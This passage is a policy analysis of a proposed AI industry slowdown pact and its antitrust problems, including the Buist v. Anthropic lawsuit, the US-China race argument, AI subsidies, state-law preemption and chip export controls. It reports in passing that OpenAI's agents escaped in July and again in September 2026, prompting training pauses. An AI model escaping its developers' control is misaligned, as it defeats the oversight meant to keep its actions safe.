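Amodei saw the legal difficulty. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies or "at least" enabled them. Enabling them would not require officials to take part, but they would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

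His rivals replied the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) collects the replies quoted in a later lawsuit. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and committed OpenAI to letting evaluators in. Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

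Altman was less worried than Amodei about the law. On 14 September he said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Why a safety pact looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law since 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn the most obvious restraints, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement to slow the improvement of a product looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

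The resemblance is economic as well as legal. Suppose two AI companies each earn $20 billion a year before development costs. Each can develop slowly for $5 billion or quickly for $10 billion, and a company that goes quickly while its rival goes slowly takes $8 billion of the rival's income. Each keeps $10 billion if both go quickly and $15 billion if both go slowly. But neither can safely slow down alone, because it would keep only $7 billion while its rival kept $18 billion.

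A pact to slow down is therefore worth $5 billion a year to each company even if AI is perfectly safe, and it may also prevent a disaster if AI is dangerous. Either way, customers wait longer for better models. Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing although all would be better off slowing together. Economists use the same model to explain why companies form cartels and why the members then cheat.

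Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ethics code, which stopped members from competing on price, by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act. AI companies would face the same problem if they argued that competition itself makes AI dangerous, which is roughly what the July letter and the September essay claim.

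### What would tell them apart

Outside verification is the most developed part of Amodei's plan. It is a weaker sign of good faith than it looks, because cartels also need to know whether their members are cheating. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, collected sales figures for a European cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics, and worked out which members had departed from their quotas. An AI evaluator would differ from AC-Treuhand mainly in what it checked and whom it told. It would be useful to the public if it published its findings on safety, but it could help a cartel if it reported only to the companies.

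Karpf doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning much less would eventually apply for one, while an evaluator on the same pay would depend on the industry's money. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the fraudulent energy company Enron. This is a good argument for having a public body choose and pay the evaluators, but a weaker one against admitting them now, since the alternative is fewer outsiders inside the companies.

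A genuine safety pact would also be narrow. The companies might agree, for example, that no model may design its successor until outsiders have reviewed the process, and still compete on everything else, including cheaper models and better products. Amodei's phrase, as quoted in the lawsuit, was "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". A limit on progress that nobody has checked is much narrower than a limit on all progress.

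A slowdown pact could easily leave out prices, but it would be hard to avoid restricting new companies. If a newcomer overtook the companies that had slowed down, the pact would protect nobody, so its members have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to bind newcomers. Companies have used safety standards to shut out competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that competition law could apply to them. AI companies could reduce the risk of shutting out competitors by applying the limits only to the most capable models, so that start-ups could freely reach the level of existing models.

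How a slowdown is set to end is another useful sign of its purpose. A slowdown meant to let safety research catch up should end when the research has caught up, or at a fixed date unless someone outside the industry extends it. Otherwise the companies decide when to end it, and Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

Public control probably matters most, and American law has a model for it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under an agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose, and the agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment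 during the pandemic. The section is usually used to increase supply, so using it to slow research would go well beyond its normal purpose, but it shows that Congress can permit cooperation without leaving competitors to supervise themselves. Amodei's suggestion that officials need not take part would not provide that public supervision.

### The reaction in Washington

President Trump used social media to reject the calls for regulation, and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that on 15 September he questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law that would let them agree on limits to development.

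A company could, without contradiction, want both a law that binds everyone and, until Congress passes one, permission to coordinate voluntarily. Ferguson's suspicion makes more sense if the exemption comes first, because companies that can already set their own limits have less reason to keep asking for a law.

In October the administration went further and called the request "moat-digging" (a moat is business slang for anything that keeps competitors out). According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This is a much larger request than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. Supporters and opponents of "the exemption" may therefore have meant different things, and the charge of moat-digging fits the broad version much better.

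Some critics on the left agreed with the administration in opposing the exemption, though they wanted more public control of AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse", but also proposes a way to structure safety talks between the companies until Washington provides "real leadership".

The idea of an antitrust exemption predated Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. When the lawsuit over the slowdown began on 18 September, Congress had enacted no exemption and no agency had issued a waiver. In mid-November the exemption was still a proposal, and most of the antitrust experts debating it opposed it.

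### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California six days after the essay appeared. Their only claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, is that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages, and hope to represent subscribers across the country.

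The plaintiffs' evidence is unusual for a conspiracy case because most of it was on the internet. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' posts as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their description of the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July.

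The request for a waiver is central to the plaintiffs' case. They argue that Amodei's remark proves the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that Altman's decision not to wait proves they intended to go ahead anyway. The argument is clever, but accepting it would punish companies for raising a legal question openly, since a company that kept quiet about its doubts would leave less evidence.

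It is also unclear whether the public statements amount to an agreement to slow down. A company can say a rival's idea is right without committing to carry it out. The only specific promise that Anthropic and OpenAI have both reportedly made is to admit evaluators, which limits neither company's output. The working group could be more serious, depending on what its members discussed.

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements as well as access to a model, so they are overcharged if companies agree to slow those improvements and keep the price the same. As an illustration, if a slowdown took 5% off the value of a $20 monthly subscription, each subscriber would lose $1 a month. For 10 million subscribers, that is $120 million a year, or $360 million after a court triples the damages. The plaintiffs concede that the effect has not yet appeared in products, because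 development takes months, but they argue that the companies' incentives have already changed.

The plaintiffs do not call the safety concerns fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own and accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, used a catastrophe argument himself, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

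Rowley's warning deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's. It supports public regulation quite well, because a public regulator answers to more people than a group of executives does. It gives much less support to the lawsuit, which would stop the private slowdown without replacing it with a public one. The plaintiffs also seek compensation because AI is improving too slowly, which fits poorly with the concern that AI may endanger people.

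As of early October, the companies had not answered the complaint, the court had not certified a class of subscribers, and the parties had not settled. Responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### Does safety cooperation need an exemption?

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, with several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One such route is the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Companies that register a joint research project under it can face only ordinary damages instead of triple ones, and courts must judge the project by the rule of reason. That could help companies develop safety tests together, but it would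 do little for a slowdown, because the act does not protect agreements that restrict the members' other research.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to unnamed antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that existing law was adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. One expert wanted "prompt (!)" answers because slow ones would be of little use to companies whose models change every few months.

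Another expert thought that relying on existing law was itself risky. If officials approve a pact because its safety benefits outweigh the harm to competition, they are making a trade-off that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably rules out, and other industries will ask for the same treatment. This expert preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one other respondent would have considered an exemption for explicit coordination. A further suggestion was to leave safety to an industry standards body, similar to what Hassabis had proposed.

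The Chamber's experts did not reject the danger. One who firmly opposed an exemption said the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect society, and called for regulation before release. Testing of the kind Amodei proposed in June would fit this description and avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that separately obey the same law have not conspired with each other.

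An official letter could reassure companies that want to share incident reports, test methods or the names of trusted evaluators, but those parts of the plan need guidance least. A letter would help less with an agreement to cap the speed of research, which is much closer to an ordinary restraint on output. A letter from one administration also would not bind private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*.

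### How the slowdown fares on the four tests

Slowing down is clearly relevant to the risk that AI companies named, because if models start to design their successors, extra time gives researchers a better chance of finding faults before they spread. The benefit depends on who takes part, since less careful developers outside the pact would use the time to catch up. Amodei's plan for coordination with China addresses this problem, but officials who argue that losing the AI race would itself be a disaster see the problem as a reason not to slow down.

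Independence is harder to judge because the companies had something to gain. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when it proposed a slowdown, and thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit the company. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Both identify a real interest, but neither shows that it came before the safety concerns.

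The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the usual account of regulatory capture does not fit a pause. One reason to agree is that capture normally restricts the rivals of the companies that seek regulation. The truck limits that Stigler studied helped the railways because they did not restrict trains, whereas a pause at the frontier would stop the leading AI companies and let those behind them narrow the gap. Musk's support also counts against the theory that the pact was meant to preserve Anthropic's lead, since his company would give up a chance to overtake it.

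This answers the charge of capture better than the charge of collusion, because cartel members also restrict themselves and profit when their rivals do the same. In the illustration above, the two companies save $5 billion each without keeping anyone out. But the saving lasts only while customers have no alternative, and Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. A cartel that needs China's cooperation to stay profitable is a poor way to make money, so safety seems the more likely reason for that part of the proposal.

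The companies' record on consistency is mixed. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators before its rivals did, and OpenAI paused training after the July breach. Fortune reported a second pause in late September, after OpenAI's agents escaped again. The pauses show that a company can stop temporarily without an exemption, although pausing to repair a security failure sets a company back much less than months of deliberate restraint.

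Anthropic also went ahead with its share offering, filing amended papers in November. Karpf, who believes Amodei is sincere, concludes that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic could reply that selling shares is not the same as training a dangerous model, and that giving up the money while others kept racing would only weaken the more careful company. That reply is reasonable for now but will be less so in the future, because new shareholders will buy in expecting rapid growth and will lose money if the company slows down. An offering that plainly warned investors that Anthropic might hold back its best models would be more consistent with the essay than one that promoted only growth.

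Whether the request is proportionate depends on which exemption the companies want. Amodei's narrow waiver is modest, but it would cover only conversations, and a real slowdown also requires the companies to accept limits on their research. A broad exemption would allow such limits, but it would also allow agreements that have little to do with safety. Congress could instead permit limits on particular kinds of dangerous research for a fixed time, with a public body choosing the evaluators and publishing their findings. Officials would then have to take part in the talks that Amodei was willing to let the companies hold without them.

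## How did losing to China become an argument for public support of AI?

The 2026 proposals for a slowdown met opposition from supporters of an older argument in Washington. They hold that losing the lead in AI to China would itself be a disaster, so nothing must be allowed to slow American AI. Companies and officials have used this argument to justify faster permits, public funding and federal limits on state AI laws.

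### The steps of the argument

The race argument starts from the claim that AI will decide which countries are powerful. In a submission to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) predicted that systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and compared them to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government with such a workforce could design weapons, break into networks and expand its economy faster than its rivals could respond. But being first may matter less if the advantage goes to whichever country uses AI most widely, as it could, and a hospital or an army may do nearly as well with a model a few months behind the best.

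Advocates then claim that the American lead is small. A week after Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that the lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January, although it rated R1's reasoning as at best equal to that of several American models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already called the two countries "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. But the Commission was comparing them across several technologies, and the leader varied by technology.

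The argument also requires a Chinese lead to be disastrous. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and contrasted "democratic AI" with AI that governments use to control their citizens or coerce other countries. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its test questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was plainly malicious, though it did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct threat. These dangers are serious, but they do not all depend on who is ahead, since anyone could download R1 while American companies were still in the lead.

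Advocates conclude that the state should help American companies build and should remove obstacles in their way. This follows only if public help would change which country leads. If Chinese developers are held back mainly by a shortage of advanced chips, as supporters of export controls hope, faster permits for American data centres may make little difference to who leads.

The race argument is older than the extinction statement, so advocates did not need to borrow it from Hinton or Altman. The Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) describes a report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned that without action the United States would probably lose its AI leadership to China within a decade. That commission wanted the Department of Defense to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Three years later, another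 commission set a more ambitious goal, that the United States be first to build a machine that outperforms people at everything.

### Similar stakes, opposite advice

The extinction warnings and the argument for racing China are about the same kind of AI. People on both sides believe that it will soon be powerful enough to decide the future, and that little time is left to influence the outcome. Those who fear loss of control conclude that developers should slow down until researchers know how to control such systems, while those who fear China conclude that developers should hurry. Both groups ask for exceptional measures, as Wæver's theory of securitisation would predict, but the race argument fits established defence policy much better because it involves a foreign enemy and calls for things that governments already know how to do, such as placing orders and approving power lines.

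Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that without public support China has a 20% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and American developers have a 3% chance of losing control of a system. Support lowers China's chance to 15% but hurries American developers, raising their chance of losing control to 5%. If the two disasters are equally bad, support is worthwhile, because it removes five percentage points of risk and adds two. It stops being worthwhile if losing control is more than two and a half times as bad as a Chinese lead. Anyone who thinks losing control means extinction will consider it far worse than that, while anyone who finds extinction absurd will put the added risk at zero.

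The example also assumes that China does not react. Chinese officials can make the same argument about an American lead. If they speed up in response, China's chance of winning may stay at 20% while both countries' systems become more dangerous.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human ability in every domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

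The Commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI projects a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others. Neither proposal concerns safety, whereas the physicists of the original Manhattan Project calculated before the first test whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

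One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. His role there is a fair reason to read the contracting proposal closely. But his interests explain little, because all 12 members approved the report and the Commission's job is to look for threats from China. The vote is weak evidence that all 12 had thought hard about AGI, since it covered the whole report.

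### What the companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, and companies, think tanks and trade groups replied by mid-March, according to Just Security. Anthropic wanted the government to set a target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, and *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (Covarrubias, 2025) puts 50 gigawatts at about 4% of American grid capacity. Anthropic expected training a single leading model to take about five gigawatts by 2027. To reach the target, it suggested speeding up permits and transmission approvals, using federal land, and possibly drawing on some existing federal funds.

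OpenAI's list was longer, and included tax credits, loans and government "offtake and guarantees", in which the state promises to buy computing power. OpenAI wanted an electricity transmission law as ambitious as the 1956 act that created the interstate highways, and suggested a national security waiver from environmental reviews. It also proposed using the Defense Production Act to give priority to data centres' orders for gas turbines and transformers, and letting families spend tax-favoured education savings on training air-conditioning technicians. The same submission cited the race with China to defend training on copyrighted work. OpenAI did not give a total cost for these requests.

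The case for subsidies is weaker than the case for permits. OpenAI wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure, and would go to projects backed by China if America moved slowly. If so much private money was available, a lack of funding was probably not the obstacle. OpenAI answered that newcomers struggle to raise enough to compete with the largest cloud companies. That argument is about competition between American companies and has little to do with China.

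In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips. Sacks, who was then Trump's AI adviser and firmly believed in the race with China, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because if one leading company failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks had the stronger case, because the race argument, even if sound, justifies support for American AI as a whole and gives no single company a claim on public money.

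The White House published the AI Action Plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan included exemptions from detailed environmental review for data centres and advised agencies to keep AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. It also backed research on controlling AI systems and government testing for national security risks. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) had called domestic construction a "national security and economic imperative" and forecast that the industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the measures on permits and testing but said that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed.

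### The Genesis Mission

Trump took up the Commission's comparison a year later. In his order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he described a "race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Genesis Mission is much more modest. The Department of Energy is to combine federal scientific data with the supercomputers at its national laboratories, so that researchers can use AI to find new materials, run experiments and design reactors. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. None of the order's six priority areas concerns the safety of AI itself.

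The order set no budget, as Scientific American noted, and came during deep cuts to research grants. The listing for the Department of Energy's grant call *The Genesis Mission* puts total funding at $293.76 million. That is about 1% of the Manhattan Project's cost of roughly $30 billion in today's money, or about $2 billion at the time.

The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) announced nearly 300 projects on 22 July. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) reports that the largest award was $60 million over three years for an Idaho National Laboratory project that uses AI to speed up the deployment of nuclear energy. In October the department made twelve further awards worth $159 million. By then it had stopped saying "AI" in much of its publicity. *Energy Department Announces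 New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", almost the same word MIRI uses for something that might wipe out humanity, to describe technology that will help to map underground heat and design rugged microchips.

The 2027 budget request involves larger sums. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows that the administration wanted to cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion, to $7.14 billion, and give $1.2 billion to a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half its money. House appropriators refused, proposing $8.53 billion for the Office of Science and nothing for the new office. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.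 Even if he is right, the request would have moved money from other sciences to AI and quantum research. A government can reasonably want that, but the race argument does not explain why the money should come from biology.

### Overriding state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI asked for federal preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies that volunteered to work with federal testers would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. OpenAI gave SB 1047, which had already been vetoed, as an example of such a rule. It argued that state laws benefit China because officials can enforce them more easily against American companies. A state can indeed fine OpenAI more easily than DeepSeek. But OpenAI also cited a figure of 781 state bills, which counted proposals, and most bills never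 become law.

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the tax and spending bill of 2025, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a second attempt by November, which also failed. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December, arguing that American companies could win a race against the country's adversaries only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.

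The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) objected to headlines that treated this as a ban. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also argued that a president cannot eliminate state laws. OpenAI had conceded in March, in a footnote to its own request, that preemption would take an act of Congress.

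An order without that power can still have an effect. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and the state replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly passing AI rules despite the president's warning.

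In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The most serious bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of 4 June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

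Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would remain in force. If the federal law gave a company 15 days to report a dangerous incident and a state gave it three, the company would have three days in that state.

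By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a preemption law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could lead to a federal standard with tougher oversight. Preemption is therefore more likely to come with safety duties than in 2025, when the moratorium offered the states nothing in exchange.

### Which measures would make a catastrophe less likely?

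Both arguments give the strongest support to protecting AI companies from theft. A spy who copies a leading model gives a rival the lead and can strip out the safeguards. Anthropic asked for new security standards and for channels through which intelligence agencies could warn developers. Government testing is also highly relevant to both arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted it, but OpenAI wanted it to be voluntary, while Anthropic thought it should become compulsory if evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks.

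Power lines, permits and tax credits may be good policies for growth, but they do nothing directly to stop an AI system from escaping control or helping a terrorist, and they may bring dangerous systems closer. Anthropic did connect them to safety, arguing that if developers cannot find power at home, they may train models in authoritarian countries with plenty of it, where governments could steal the models or pressure the companies. This is a reason to build enough American power to train the most capable models. It gives little support to subsidies for the many data centres that only run trained models for customers, which are the subject of some of the local opposition.

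The government could have used its support for AI growth to improve safety by attaching conditions. In January 2025 President Joe Biden signed an order offering federal land for AI data centres, subject to security rules and evaluations of the national security risks of models trained there. Trump revoked the order that July. The conditions would have cost companies little compared with the value of the sites, and without them the public gets less in return for its help.

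Preemption with no federal replacement fails the relevance test. Colorado's original act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and repealing it does not help anyone build a better model than DeepSeek's. Preempting California's SB 53 would be worse, because it would remove a rule about catastrophic risk. An equally broad and strict federal law would be different, because companies would have less paperwork and the public would lose no protection.

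### The case for setting standards from the lead

Supporters of the race argument can reasonably reply that the leader can set safety standards more easily. A developer with an eight-month lead can spend five months testing a model and still release it first, but a developer with a two-month lead cannot. Dangerous abilities also tend to appear first in the most capable models, so the leader's government can study them earliest and, if necessary, stop them. The June 2026 restrictions on GPT-5.6 and two Anthropic models support this argument, since American officials could not have obtained such restrictions from a Chinese company.

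The reply works only if developers use their lead to be more cautious, and a narrow lead gives them little time for that. This is a problem for people who say both that the lead is slipping away and that it makes AI safer. Public support might solve it by widening the lead, but officials would then have to say how large a lead is enough to start slowing down. Sacks's objection that China would move ahead while American models waited for approval applies to a lead of any size, so an advocate who always accepts it never gets the safety that was supposed to justify the race.

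The administration's actions support the reply better than its rhetoric does. Its officials say almost any delay helps China, yet in one month they delayed two leading American developers because they thought the security risk was high enough. They evidently accept that some concerns justify slowing American AI.

### Companies that have made both arguments

OpenAI has emphasised different things to different audiences. In its March 2025 submission, less than two years after Altman signed the extinction statement and asked for licences, the company mentioned cyber attacks and biological, chemical and nuclear threats but not extinction. It also asked for protection from the kind of state law most similar to what Altman had requested. His support for pacing in September 2026 partly reflects new evidence, particularly the July escape. But OpenAI's 2025 position was by far the most convenient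 one for a company then seeking permits, public contracts and relief from regulation.

Anthropic made both arguments in a single document, asking for testing and security alongside its 50 gigawatts. Amodei also opposed the ten-year moratorium in a newspaper article in June 2025, calling it too blunt, when staying silent would have been easier. This is good evidence that the company did not want the race argument to be used to remove safety rules. Its submission was weaker on accidents. It focused mainly on misuse and theft, and touched on control in a request for a study of security for "highly agentic" models, which act with little supervision. One reader of Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong wished that the company had admitted that things could go wrong without anyone intending harm, and had proposed something like a speed limit.

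Eighteen months later Amodei proposed one. He could reasonably say that building capacity does not commit anyone to using it recklessly, and that America needs a strong position before it can bargain with China over the pace. But 50 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $2.5 trillion, based on a common industry estimate of around $50 billion a gigawatt, and the investors who paid for them would expect them to run at full speed.

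## Do chip export controls follow from catastrophe risk?

The race argument supports holding Chinese developers back as well as helping American ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, under presidents of both parties. Some of the strongest advocates of the controls also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. The best known of them, Dario Amodei, runs a company that competes with Chinese developers.

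### What the controls restrict

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips need a licence mainly by their speed. It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, above the main threshold of 4,800.

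A company needs a licence to sell a chip above the threshold to a Chinese buyer, and officials have usually presumed that they should refuse. The controls also cover the machines that make chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced of these, and China cannot legally buy them. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his Senate testimony as Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025) calls the machines America's most durable leverage. A country that cannot make its own chips can stockpile or smuggle them, but it has to keep doing so.

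### From chips to danger

The safety case for the controls runs from chips to computing power, from computing power to capability, and from capability to danger.

The controls have reduced Chinese computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated how much power the site could use from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to American export controls, and expect Horinger to remain far behind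 Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

Running at 40% of their top speed, 81,000 H100s would still perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the training threshold in California's SB 1047, in about five weeks. Colossus 2 would need two and a half days. The controls have therefore slowed China down without keeping it below the amount of computing that Californian legislators thought worth regulating.

The link between computing power and capability is looser, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, with about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people shocked by DeepSeek's low costs had missed a long trend of falling costs across the industry. If efficiency gains cut the computing needed for a given ability fourfold every year, a developer with a fourteenth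 of the leader's computing power would reach that ability almost two years after the leader.

The best Chinese models trail by less than that, partly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power China can use remotely this year at the equivalent of one million H100s, about twelve times Horinger's capacity. Chhabra adds that Chinese developers train smaller models to imitate American ones, which saves them much of the cost of discovery.

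Chip controls probably help most against misuse. Chinese companies publish open-weight models whose safeguards users can remove. If a shortage of chips delayed a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by a year, hospitals and power companies would have an extra year to fix the flaws that American models find. The controls do less to prevent loss of control, because the most capable systems are American. They could not have prevented the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. At best they reduce the number of developers near the frontier and give the leaders more time to be careful.

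### Three reasons for one policy

Officials and advocates give three reasons for the controls and often merge them. The oldest, military denial, is to keep AI out of Chinese weapons, intelligence agencies and cyber units. This reason doesn't depend on catastrophe risk, since governments have long tried to keep useful technology from rival armies. It applies to civilian buyers only because China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces.

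Gaining time is the reason for chip export controls most closely tied to catastrophe risk. A longer lead gives American developers more time for testing, as supporters of the race argument say, and gives governments more time to negotiate a treaty. A government that wanted that time for safety would presumably also limit its own developers and tell China what agreement could end the controls.

The remaining reason is to keep a commercial lead, which can support either banning chip sales to China or allowing them. A ban protects American AI developers from Chinese competition, while allowing sales earns money for American chipmakers and may keep Chinese customers dependent on them.

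Someone worried about dangerous models might prefer that a Chinese company rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre rather than train on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, because the data centre can report what its customers do and cut them off. Someone who wants the largest possible lead over China will see the rental only as a loophole in the export controls.

### How the official reasons changed

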